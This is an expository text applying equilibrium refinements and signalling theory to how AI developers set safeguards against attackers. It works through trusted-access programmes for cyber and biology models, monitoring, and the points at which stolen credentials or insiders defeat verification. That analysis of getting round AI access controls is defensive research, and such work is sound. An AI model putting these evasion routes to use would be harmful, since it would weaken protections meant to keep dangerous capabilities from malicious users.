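The minimum probabilities can differ from one action to another, and an equilibrium passes if any one pattern of mistakes supports it. This leaves room for some strange equilibria. In the following game, which resembles one devised by the economist Roger Myerson, both players receive the payoff shown:

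| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Bottom | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The players do best with Top and Left, but Centre and Middle also form a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Suppose the column player intends to play Middle, but plays Left and Right by mistake with probability δ each. The row player then gets δ − 9δ = −8δ on average from Top and −7δ from Centre, so she prefers Centre. The game is symmetric, so the column player prefers Middle for the same reason.

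Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, ruled out such cases by assuming that players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. In his proper equilibrium, a player chooses the worse of two actions at most ε times as often as the better one. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that the best action has a probability of roughly 1, the second best roughly ε, the third roughly ε², and so on. When the row player chooses Centre, the column player loses 7 by playing Right and nothing by playing Left. Right is therefore a much rarer mistake than Left, so the row player does better with Top, and the equilibrium of Centre and Middle disappears.

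Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, object that this assumption about mistakes is very specific and not necessarily well founded. It is also hard for a developer to apply, because the developer would have to know the attacker's payoffs to tell which mistakes are worse for him.

All these definitions assume that players choose from finite lists. If a player can choose any number between 0 and 1, she cannot give every number a positive probability. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by requiring robustness to each possible set of mistakes separately. A developer faces much the same problem in practice because people can type so many different prompts.

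### Whether players should fear their own mistakes

When players move more than once, Selten's definition makes each player allow for her own future mistakes as well as her opponent's, which can lead to odd choices. For example, suppose a safety team can decide a difficult case itself tomorrow or pass it to an outside auditor. The right decision is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and everybody knows which is which. Keeping the case and deciding correctly is never worse than passing it on, and is better if the auditor makes a mistake. But if the team assumes that it is more likely than the auditor to make a mistake, it will pass the case on.

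A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Passing the case on is weakly dominated, yet Selten's condition allows it. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) rules it out. It requires each player, at every decision, to allow for mistakes by the others but assume that she will make none herself from then on. In *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, Blume and Meier (2019) present quasi-perfect equilibrium as the solution to the problem of dominated strategies.

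Many theorists now prefer van Damme's version. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) uses it as the standard for reasoning backwards through a game. Farina and Sandholm quote the mathematician Jean-François Mertens, who called it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". The choice is less clear for an AI developer, which may have good reason to plan for its own mistakes because filters break and models sometimes give replies that their training should have prevented.

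### When only the opponent makes mistakes

Farina and Sandholm consider a computer that plays against a person. Their one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium assumes that only the person makes mistakes. The computer plays an ordinary best reply to the person's strategy, mistakes included, and the analyst again lets the probability of mistakes approach zero.

Part of the appeal is that this equilibrium is easier to compute. In a zero-sum game where each player moves once, the linear program maximises

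guaranteed payoff + ε × (total gain from the opponent's possible mistakes).

The gain from a mistake is the amount the computer earns beyond its guarantee when the opponent makes that mistake. If ε is small enough, the program first maximizes the guarantee, then uses the second term to choose among the strategies that achieve that maximum.

ε appears only in the quantity to be maximised, so the set of allowed strategies stays the same as ε shrinks. With ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium, ε also affects the limits in the constraints. With Selten's version, it affects the coefficients of the constraints, where tiny numbers can cause serious rounding errors. Farina and Sandholm start with ε at one millionth, solve the program and test whether the solution would remain optimal as ε shrinks to zero. If it wouldn't, they divide ε by 1,000 and solve again. They can start from the previous solution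 because it still satisfies every constraint.

They compared running times on six games. In the five smaller games, the one-sided version was about 1.5 to 5 times as fast to compute as the ordinary quasi-perfect one. The largest game, with 21.6 million possible endings, was the final stage of a poker hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals. There, the one-sided calculation took about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other. The ordinary quasi-perfect calculation failed for one of the players, and Selten's failed for both.

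The probabilities of the assumed mistakes must be chosen carefully when players move several times. Farina and Sandholm give a sequence of two mistakes a minimum probability of ε², a sequence of three ε³, and so on. They found a small game where using ε for every sequence instead produces an equilibrium that is not even subgame perfect. In that game, a player who wants to make a first mistake as rarely as possible has to split her next move evenly between a good action and a clearly worse one.

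Farina and Sandholm tested the strategies against imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of a self-play algorithm that gradually approaches equilibrium. The refined strategies usually earned more than the equilibria that two commercial solvers returned. Sometimes, as in some results for the game Liar's Dice, a solver happened to find a strategy that better exploited an opponent's particular mistakes. Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a first smoke test and do not treat it as proof of an advantage against people. Computing the refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long as computing ordinary equilibria.

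Just excluding dominated strategies may be enough. Farina and Sandholm cite earlier experiments on small games in which this worked as well as the trembling-hand refinements and took a fraction of the computing time.

### Responding only to the observed mistake

All of these refinements fix the full strategy before play begins, so they have to account for mistakes that may never happen. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, starts from the move the opponent has actually made. An opponent who makes a move they should never make has clearly erred, but that is no reason to expect every other possible error from them, so Ganzfried assumes they are otherwise as rational as possible.

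The formal definition adds only the condition that the opponent's total probability of making the observed move, across everything he might privately know, is at least ε. The analyst finds the Nash equilibria under this condition and again lets ε shrink to zero. The analyst must repeat the calculation for each unexpected move.

Ganzfried illustrates the idea with a simplified poker game. Each player puts 50 cents into the pot. One player, the bettor, receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and looks at it. He can check (bet nothing), bet $1 or bet $2. The other player, the caller, sees the bet but not the hand. She can call (match the bet) or fold and give up the pot.

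In equilibrium, the bettor always bets $2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, he bluffs two-thirds of the time, also betting $2, and checks otherwise. The caller calls a $2 bet one-third of the time. The bettor never bets $1, so the caller's reply to that bet is off-path. Let α be the probability that she calls a $1 bet. The payoffs below leave out the 50 cents each player has already paid.

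- With a winning hand, a $2 bet earns the bettor 3 if she calls and 1 if she folds, an average of 5/3. A $1 bet earns 2 or 1, an average of 1 + α. He prefers the $1 bet only if α is more than 2/3.
- With a losing hand, checking earns him 0, and so does a $2 bluff on average. A $1 bluff earns −1 if she calls and 1 if she folds, an average of 1 − 2α. He prefers the $1 bluff only if α is less than 1/2.

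Any α from 1/2 to 2/3 therefore belongs to a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried proves that four earlier refinements rule out none of these values: Selten's trembling-hand perfection, quasi-perfection, one-sided quasi-perfection, and a form of Myerson's properness applied at each decision.

They keep it because they allow many patterns of mistakes. Suppose the bettor makes the $1 bet by mistake twice as often with a winning hand as with a losing one. If the caller calls, she loses $1 two-thirds of the time and gains $2 one-third of the time, so she averages $0, the same as folding. She is then willing to call with any probability. Myerson's condition doesn't rule out this pattern, because it compares mistakes the bettor might make with the same hand, while the pattern depends on how often the bettor makes a mistake with different hands.

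Observable perfection selects a single value of α. A $1 bet with a winning hand costs the bettor 5/3 − (1 + α) = 2/3 − α compared with his best play, and a $1 bet with a losing hand costs him 2α − 1. The game is zero-sum, so the caller gains whatever the bettor loses.

| Probability of calling a $1 bet | Caller's gain if he has a winning hand | Caller's gain if he has a losing hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
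| 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The caller doesn't know which hand he has, so she maximises the smaller of her two possible gains. That happens when they are equal: 2/3 − α = 2α − 1, so α = 5/9. (The last line of Ganzfried's derivation misprints this as 5/6.) She then gains 1/9 whichever hand he has. The midpoint of the range, 7/12, guarantees her only 1/12.

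The definition leads to the same answer because it lets the bettor choose which hand to make the mistake with. If α is below 5/9, he loses less by making the mistake with a losing hand, so he makes it only then. But then the caller should always call, which contradicts α being below 5/9. If α is above 5/9, he makes the mistake only with a winning hand, so she should always fold, which contradicts α being above 5/9. Therefore α must equal 5/9.

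A linear program finds this strategy too. It maximises

guaranteed payoff + ε × w,

where w is the extra amount that the caller is sure to gain from the observed move, whatever the bettor's hand. Farina and Sandholm's program counts the total gain from all possible mistakes instead, and it gives every single mistake the same weight. In this game it would choose α = 2/3, where the two gains have their highest total but one of them is 0. The two programs therefore recommend opposite sides of the midpoint, even though both protect the caller equally well against perfect play.

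Ganzfried also considers what the caller might infer from a $1 bet, such as that the bettor doesn't realise $2 is better. The caller could then treat the game as one where $1 is the largest possible bet, and call half the time. Ganzfried finds this explanation more natural than the one that leads to 2/3, but would use either only with some evidence about how the opponent thinks. Under the intuitive criterion, a refinement for games with hidden information, a player who sees an unexpected move instead asks which kinds of opponent could have gained from it.

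Both programs run in polynomial time, but linear programs for very large games can still need too much memory. The strongest poker AIs have relied on methods that pass through the game tree many times, improving the strategy a little each time. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) adapts this approach to Selten's refinement.

### Refinements for a developer that commits first

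A released model is closer to a Stackelberg commitment, and ties matter there as well. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. All such equilibria give the defender the same payoff, but *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) shows why her choice among them can still matter. In one of its examples, a defender has two guards, each of whom can protect any one of three targets.

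| | Defender: unguarded / guarded | Attacker: unguarded / guarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target 1 | 3 / 4 | 9 / 6 |
| Target 2 | 2 / 3 | 7 / 6 |
| Target 3 | 4 / 6 | 10 / 8 |

The attacker values the third target so highly that he gets 8 from attacking it even when a guard is always there. The defender has to guard the first target at least a third of the time to keep him from preferring it. She gets 6 however she uses the rest of the second guard's time.

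But something may stop the attacker from reaching the third target. If the second guard is always at the first target, the attacker strikes the unguarded second target and the defender gets 2. If the guard spends three-quarters of his time at the first target and a quarter at the second, the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker. By the usual convention he then strikes the first, and the defender gets 3.75. She gives up nothing for this protection, because the guard's time was spare.

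An and colleagues turn this into a general rule. The defender first maximises her payoff at the target the attacker likes best, then at the one he would attack if he couldn't reach that target, and so on down the list. The attacker in their model has the same aims as before but fewer options, and he picks the best one left rather than making a mistake. Many attackers on AI systems are like this, since they may lack an account, a skill or the money for their preferred attack. On 100 randomly generated games for each setting, the refined strategies gave the defender the same payoff as a standard solver's at the first target and much higher payoffs at the next four. They also did better when the defender had slightly misjudged the attacker's payoffs.

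*Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (2018) shows that earlier refinements can fail when guards' movements are restricted, and offers new algorithms that perform better against a boundedly rational attacker.

When the game has several stages, the defender's plan should also make sense at points that the players can reach only by mistake. To achieve this, Marchesi and colleagues combine commitment with quasi-perfection. The defender chooses the best commitment at every stage while allowing for the attacker's future mistakes, and the attacker allows for the defender's. Finding such a commitment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm found approximate solutions in games with thousands of decision points, far fewer than the number of conversations a language model can have.

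An and colleagues' refinement requires spare resources. In the two-route example, the only best commitment is x = 1/3. If something prevents the attacker from committing fraud, he turns to severe harm and the developer loses 6.67. The refinement cannot reduce this loss, because it never lowers the developer's payoff against the expected attack.

### Refinement and worst-case safety

In a two-player zero-sum game, refinement never weakens the developer's guarantee, because it selects among Nash equilibrium strategies and all of these are minimax. The developer can therefore pick the equilibrium strategy that responds best to mistakes, and the only drawback is extra computing time.

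In general-sum games this no longer holds, because the attack that is best for the attacker may not be the worst for the developer. Ganzfried notes that a Nash equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee in such games. A refinement can even rule out the developer's safest option. In the sabotage game, withholding the product guarantees the developer a payoff of 1. Under both subgame perfection and trembling-hand perfection, the developer releases it instead, which yields 3 if the attacker acts in his own interest and 0 if he carries out his threat from spite. Both refinements exclude the threat as empty, which is a mistake if the attacker, like NotPetya's makers, wants destruction.

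Under one-sided quasi-perfection, by contrast, the equilibrium in which the developer gives in survives in this game if the developer never makes a mistake. The developer then never releases the product by accident, so the attacker's plan to sabotage it is never tested. Farina and Sandholm warn against using their refinement in general-sum games for this reason. Ganzfried sees no such obstacle to using observable perfection in such games but leaves the details to later work.

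In the two-route example, refinement makes no difference. In the only Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3 and both sides already use every option with positive probability. Adding rare mistakes changes nothing, so the equilibrium passes all the trembling-hand tests, but it still leaves the developer badly exposed to severe harm.

General-sum games are also harder to solve, with or without refinement. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude from decades of results that finding a refined equilibrium is mostly no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in the same kind of game.

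### When mistakes are common

Trembling-hand refinements apply in the limit where mistakes become vanishingly rare. A real attacker may make mistakes often, and then the defender's best reply can be a strategy that is not part of any equilibrium.

Suppose the bettor in the poker game is a beginner who bets $1 equally often with winning and losing hands. If the caller always calls a $1 bet, she gains $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average gain of $0.50. If she calls with probability 5/9, she averages only about $0.28. She should therefore call every time, although in every equilibrium she calls at most two-thirds of the time. But the bettor may notice that she always calls and bet $1 whenever he has a winning hand. He would then earn $2 on each of those hands instead of the roughly $1.67 he would get from a $2 bet, and she would lose an extra third of a dollar each time.

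In *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, Farina (2021) gives this as a reason to play an equilibrium against professionals, who quickly exploit any departure from it. Against weaker opponents, this caution can mean missing large gains. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium gives irrational behaviour a fixed probability instead of letting it shrink to zero.

Honest users also send language models many of the prompts that a rational attacker would avoid. In the prompt game, suppose an honest user sends the alarming-sounding prompt in 5% of conversations. The model that answers it unsafely 40% of the time then gives an unsafe answer in 2% of all conversations. Once the developer includes these users in the game, the prompt is no longer off-path, and ordinary Nash equilibrium requires the good answer.

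## Inferring intent from unexpected requests

The trembling-hand refinements treat an unexpected move as a slip. But people also make unexpected moves on purpose, and a deliberate move is evidence about who made it. Suppose a user offers proof of identity, unasked, before requesting help with a security flaw. A developer that treats the offer as an accident learns nothing from it, but it may learn a good deal by considering which kinds of users would have a reason to make such an offer.

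### Signalling games and beliefs

In a signalling game, a sender knows something about himself, called his type, and takes an action. A receiver sees the action but not the type, and then responds. The standard examples in *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) include workers who get more education to show their ability and company founders who keep shares to show that they believe in the firm. In both cases the sender gives something up by taking the action. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it, as when a user writes "I am a nurse" in a prompt.

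Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, brought beliefs into the definition of equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, at every point where a player might have to decide, including off-path ones, she has a belief about what has happened so far, and her decision must be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game given that belief. Beliefs must also be consistent. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, describe consistent beliefs as limits. The analyst takes a series of strategies that approach the equilibrium, uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities) to work out the beliefs that follow from each, and finds the limit of those beliefs.

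This is a weak restriction in a signalling game because, as in the poker example, different patterns of mistakes can justify almost any belief about the sender.

### An access example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A user wants help with a task that has both good and bad uses. He first chooses whether to verify his identity, and the developer then gives him either full help or a limited answer.

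| | Legitimate user (90% of users) | Malicious user (10% of users) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of verifying | 1 | 5 |
| Value to him of full help | 4 | 4 |
| Value to him of a limited answer | 1 | 1 |
| Developer's payoff from full help | 1 | −20 |
| Developer's payoff from a limited answer | 0 | 0 |

Verifying costs a malicious user more because he must either obtain false documents or leave a trail that leads to him.

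If the developer believes that a user is malicious with probability p, its average payoff from full help is (1−p) − 20p = 1 − 21p. This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the developer knows only that 10% of users are malicious, its average payoff from full help is −1.1, so it gives a limited answer.

In one equilibrium, nobody verifies and everybody gets a limited answer. The developer would give a limited answer even to somebody who verified, because it believes that such a person is malicious with probability above 1/21. A legitimate user who verified would then end up with 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 1, so he doesn't verify. Since nobody verifies, the developer never gets to test its belief.

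Even a developer that draws no conclusion from verification thinks the user is malicious with probability 10%, which is more than enough. Kreps and Wilson's definition allows this belief. If users of both types verify by mistake once in a thousand times, a tenth of those who verify are malicious, and that proportion stays the same however rare the mistakes become.

In the other equilibrium, called separating, the two types act differently. Legitimate users verify, get full help and end up with 4 − 1 = 3. Malicious users don't verify and get 1, since verifying would leave them with −1 even if they got full help. The developer gains 0.9 per user on average, compared with 0 when nobody verifies. Malicious users do equally well in both equilibria, so nobody is better off in the first.

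### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed ruling out such equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017) describes their best-known test, the intuitive criterion. An equilibrium fails the test if some type of sender would gain by sending the unexpected message, provided the receiver then recognised that type, and if no other type could gain by sending it, whatever the receiver believed.

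The equilibrium in which nobody verifies fails on both counts. Verifying would raise a legitimate user's payoff from 1 to 3 if the developer recognised him as legitimate, but would lower a malicious user's payoff from 1 to −1 even if the developer mistook him for legitimate. The developer should therefore conclude that anyone who verifies is legitimate, and give full help. Legitimate users then have a reason to verify, and only the separating equilibrium remains.

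Wolitzky explains the idea as an unspoken speech in which the sender says he would have no reason to do this if he were the other type. The inference is safer here than in many textbook cases because every user gets at least a limited answer, so a malicious user who verifies is worse off for it whatever he expects the developer to do.

This kind of reasoning is called forward induction. The analyst treats an earlier move as deliberate and infers what the player was trying to achieve, whereas subgame perfection considers only what is still to come. Cho and Kreps, and the economists Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, drew on strategic stability, a 1986 theory by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens about whether a set of equilibria survives every small perturbation of the players' strategies. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) give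 stability a firmer basis. They show that in almost all games, any method of selecting equilibria must select stable outcomes if it respects backward induction and its results don't change when the analyst adds irrelevant strategies or players. They call checking stability directly "a forbidding task" and suggest forward induction as one of several practical ways to approximate it.

### Divinity

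The intuitive criterion excludes a type of user only if he cannot gain at all from deviating. Suppose verifying lowers a malicious user's payoff by 2 instead of 5. With full help his payoff would then be 2, more than the 1 he gets without verifying, so the criterion no longer excludes him or rules out the equilibrium in which nobody verifies.

Banks and Sobel's 1987 refinements also depend on how easily each type is tempted to verify. Let f be the probability that a verified user gets full help. Verifying then raises the value of the answer by 3f on average, so it is worthwhile for a legitimate user if f is above 1/3 and for a malicious one if f is above 2/3. Whenever the malicious user would at least break even, the legitimate one would therefore strictly gain. Under D1, a strict version of the test, the developer must rule out the malicious type, which removes the equilibrium in which nobody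 verifies. Under divinity, the milder version, the developer only has to consider the malicious type no more likely than before. An 8% belief that the user is malicious meets that condition and is still above 1/21, so the equilibrium survives.

Removing the bad equilibrium barely helps the developer in this case. If the developer gave full help to everyone who verified, all the malicious users would verify too. In the remaining equilibrium, all legitimate users and 45% of malicious ones verify, and the developer gives full help to two-thirds of those who verify. Full help and a limited answer are then equally good for the developer, so its average gain is 0.

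It can do better by committing first. If it announces that slightly less than two-thirds of verified users will get full help, malicious users stay away, legitimate users still come, and it gains almost 0.6 per user. A real access programme wouldn't use a lottery, but a tier that gives verified users only part of the extra help would work in much the same way.

### When malicious users verify too

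Suppose that, with the original costs, all legitimate users verify, but so does a share s of malicious users, perhaps because they have misjudged those costs. Giving full help to everyone who verifies then yields an average of 0.9 − 2s per user.

| Share of malicious users who verify | Malicious share among the verified | Developer's average gain per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 0.5 |
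| 45% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | −1.1 |

Full help becomes a mistake once more than 45% of malicious users verify. If the process puts off legitimate users and only half of them verify, the threshold falls to 22.5%, so a tedious form can make a programme less safe. Higher stakes also lower the threshold. It would be 0.45% if the developer lost 2,000 instead of 20 by giving a malicious user full help.

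Now suppose that malicious users can buy stolen credentials, which cut their cost of verifying to 0.5. Full help would leave them with 3.5, far more than 1, so the intuitive criterion no longer excludes them. Malicious users now gain from verifying if f is above 1/6, while legitimate users still need f to be above 1/3, so under D1 the developer should now infer that anyone who verifies is malicious. The only equilibrium outcome left is that nobody verifies. Commitment doesn't help either, because any chance of full help that attracts legitimate users also attracts malicious ones. If less than 45% of malicious users have stolen credentials, full help remains worthwhile.

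The inference can also fail without theft, because a malicious user who values full help at more than 6 will accept the full payoff loss of 5 to get it. The most dangerous attackers may well value it most. A developer that planned for the worst case would therefore give everybody a limited answer, which guarantees the developer a payoff of 0, and would forgo the 0.9 per user that verification could bring.

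### Objections to the criterion

The best-known objection is the "Stiglitz critique", named after the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Wolitzky explains that if senders can make these unspoken speeches, the speeches and the conclusions drawn from them should be part of the game, so the receiver should also draw conclusions about senders who stay silent.

Suppose, in a variation on the access example, that verifying lowers a malicious user's payoff by 3.5, and that a limited answer does a little good if the user is legitimate and a little harm if the user is malicious. When nobody verifies, a malicious user gets 1. Verifying would give him at most 0.5, so the criterion rules out that a user who verifies is malicious. But once legitimate users verify, only malicious users remain unverified, and the developer has reason to block them completely. They then get 0 without verifying, so they would gain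 by verifying if it gave them 0.5. The criterion compared verifying with a limited answer that malicious users would no longer receive.

Another complaint is that the criterion can favour wasteful signals. Suppose that 1% of workers have ability 1 and the rest have ability 2, that employers pay each worker his expected ability, and that the cost of education to a worker is the amount he gets divided by his ability. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.99. The criterion rules this out because an able worker could get a tiny amount of education, just enough that a less able one would not copy him even for a wage of 2. It selects the outcome in which able workers get one unit of education and end up with 1.5 after paying for it, while the others end up with 1. Everybody is worse off than with no education, and would be even if only one worker in a million had low ability. Cai, Riley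 and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, propose a different test, which considers deviations by groups of similar types, partly to avoid selecting separating equilibria where they make no sense.

However, Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, reach the same kind of selection with a different test. They look for deviations that exactly one set of types would gain from, whatever the receiver believed about which of those types had deviated. In a broad class of signalling games, only the least wasteful separating outcome is immune to such deviations.

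Other economists have tried to do without unspoken speeches. One approach is to model a large population of senders and receivers who are still learning how to play. Senders experiment, so receivers see the unusual messages and find out who sends them. Wolitzky reports that a 2021 model of this kind, by Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg, leads to a condition stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game. The learning approach is probably the most useful reply for a developer, because a developer can open a pilot programme and see who applies.

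A second approach assumes that observing the message slightly reduces the receiver's payoff. It supports the criterion in Cho and Kreps's own example, where a bully decides whether to pick a fight after seeing what a stranger has for breakfast. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. In the equilibrium that the criterion rules out, everyone eats quiche because the bully would attack a beer drinker. But a bully who never expected to see beer would have no reason to watch, so he could not single out beer drinkers to attack. The approach does not support the criterion in the access example. A developer that gives everyone a limited answer has no reason to look at anyone's papers, so nobody has a reason to show them.

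All these arguments also assume that the sender has thought about what his action will convey. If an attacker verifies because he hasn't considered the consequences, the inference fails even if he uses no stolen credentials.

### Verified access in 2025 and 2026

AI developers now run programmes that resemble the example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) starts from the same ambiguity, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who has to fix them or someone who wants to break in. The company therefore based access to its more permissive cyber tools on identity and trust. By April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offering the highest tiers GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model that refuses less readily.

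The limited answer has a counterpart too. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT‑5.3‑Codex to an older model that is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic sells a single model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the two differ only in their safeguards, and users can get Mythos only through a trusted access programme.

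These developers publish their rules in advance, which removes the puzzle of what to believe about an unexpected verification. They have chosen the equilibrium by committing to it. They still have to make verification much more costly for malicious users than for honest ones, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, does this by asking for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous:

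| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also a record of security testing, and background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |

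A passport check takes an honest applicant a few minutes, but it gives investigators the name of a malicious one. A real testing firm already has a record of published research or past client work, which is slow to fake. But neither check does much against an insider at a real firm, who can pass both as easily as his colleagues.

Several other rules guard against stolen credentials. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login methods for the two higher tiers and, from December 15, 2026, for Defense Access. OpenAI, whose programme is now called Daybreak, requires individual members to register a physical security key whose login credential can't be copied. The key costs honest and malicious applicants the same, so it doesn't help to tell them apart, but it makes someone else's verified account harder to take over. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber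 access* reports that members who don't comply go back to the standard level of access.

Developers can also penalise misuse after granting access. Anthropic monitors most members for misuse and can withdraw access at any time. Such monitoring lowers the expected loss from a malicious user who gets through, which the example fixes at 20, and gives him less reason to verify.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected lower-tier accounts and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

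Biology programmes are more restrictive, as the much lower threshold for very large losses would suggest. OpenAI began building one around the time it released its ChatGPT agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims if somebody uses its access in breach of the terms. An honest laboratory expects to pay little under such terms, while a front organisation risks a lot if it has assets and OpenAI can find it.

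OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) adds that organisations using the company's specialised biology model must restrict access to approved users in secure environments. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field more permissive biology safeguards.

In the separating equilibrium, everybody who doesn't verify is malicious, but real users can be unverified for innocent reasons. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and rejects applicants under 18, and an independent researcher cannot join Anthropic's higher tiers. Many others don't need special access, since Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code and patch known flaws. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat a lack of verification as a sign of bad intent. It also cannot easily tell how close it is to the equivalent of the 45% threshold,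 because it can count only the malicious members it catches.

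## Predicting attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers often choose badly, as malicious users do when they misjudge the cost of verification. If an attacker errs in a quarter of his attempts, the developer would do better to predict which errors he will make, and how often, than to treat them as vanishingly rare trembles.

### Quantal response

Most attempts to do this build on work by two economists. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took statistical models of individual choice and put them into games. In the usual version, called logit, an attacker chooses attack i with probability

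q(i) = e^(λ·U(i)) / Σ e^(λ·U(k)),

where U(i) is his expected gain from attack i and the sum runs over all the attacks open to him. If one attack is worth d more to him than another, he chooses it e^(λd) times as often. Cheap mistakes are therefore common and expensive ones rare.

The parameter λ sets how reliably the attacker picks the best attack. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the best one. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same formula describes someone who misjudges the value of each attack by a random amount and then picks the one that looks best.

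In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this noisy way and correctly anticipates the noise in everyone else's choices. In the two-route example, with λ = 1 on both sides and a reviewer who can check for only one danger, the reviewer checks for severe harm (route A) about 44% of the time and the attacker chooses A about 27% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the noise disappears, such equilibria approach Nash equilibria (here 1/3 for the reviewer and 2/7 for the attacker). In almost every game, this process singles out one Nash equilibrium, so quantal response can also serve as a refinement.

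A developer that computes its safeguards with software has little reason to add noise to its own choice. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) therefore assumes that only the attacker errs, and looks for the defender's best commitment against that attacker. Later authors call the solution a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium.

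### The two-route example with an imprecise attacker

Suppose that λ = 1 and that the attacker observes x, the share of scrutiny on severe harm (route A). He gains 3(1−x) from severe harm and 6x from fraud (route B), so he chooses severe harm with probability 1/(1 + e^(9x−3)). The developer's expected loss is lowest at x ≈ 0.55. The attacker then gains 1.35 from severe harm and 3.30 from fraud, and he chooses severe harm about 12.5% of the time. The developer loses 4.5 when the attacker chooses severe harm and 2.2 when he chooses fraud, an average of 2.49.

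With minimax (x = 5/7), the developer loses 2.86 against the same attacker, as against any other. With the commitment designed for a perfectly rational attacker (x = 1/3), the developer loses 4.0 on average. At that split both routes are worth 2 to the attacker, so he is equally likely to choose either, and half the time the developer loses 6.67.

A more skilled attacker doesn't help the developer here, because a quantal attacker splits an exact tie evenly however large λ is. Even at λ = 1,000, the developer loses 4.0 at x = 1/3 but only 1.36 at x = 0.34. The convention that the attacker breaks ties in the developer's favour is therefore badly wrong for an attacker who is very good but not perfect, unless the developer raises x slightly to break the tie.

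The best defence changes a lot with λ:

| λ | Best x | Chance that he attacks A | Expected loss | Loss if he always attacks the worse route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.27 | 0.71 | 29% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 12% | 2.49 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 1% | 1.58 | 6.15 |
| towards infinity | towards 0.33 | towards 0% | towards 1.33 | towards 6.67 |

An attacker who picks at random is equally likely to take either route, so the developer should put all its scrutiny on the more harmful one. An attacker who rarely makes mistakes almost always commits fraud, so the developer can move most of its scrutiny there. The most damaging attacker is in between, at λ ≈ 0.27. His mistakes lead him to choose the two routes in the same proportions that a saboteur would choose on purpose, and the best reply to him is minimax. This pattern depends on the payoffs, and arises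 here because an attacker who makes no mistakes prefers the route that harms the developer less.

The last column shows the risk of relying on the model. With x = 0.55, the developer loses 0.37 less on average than under minimax if the attacker is quantal with λ = 1. If the attacker instead wants severe harm every time, the developer loses 4.5.

### Estimating λ

The standard way to find λ is maximum likelihood, which selects the value that would have made the observed choices most probable. If N(i) attackers chose attack i, the analyst looks for the λ that maximises

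Σ N(i) · log q(i).

Yang and colleagues show that this function has a single peak, so a computer finds it easily.

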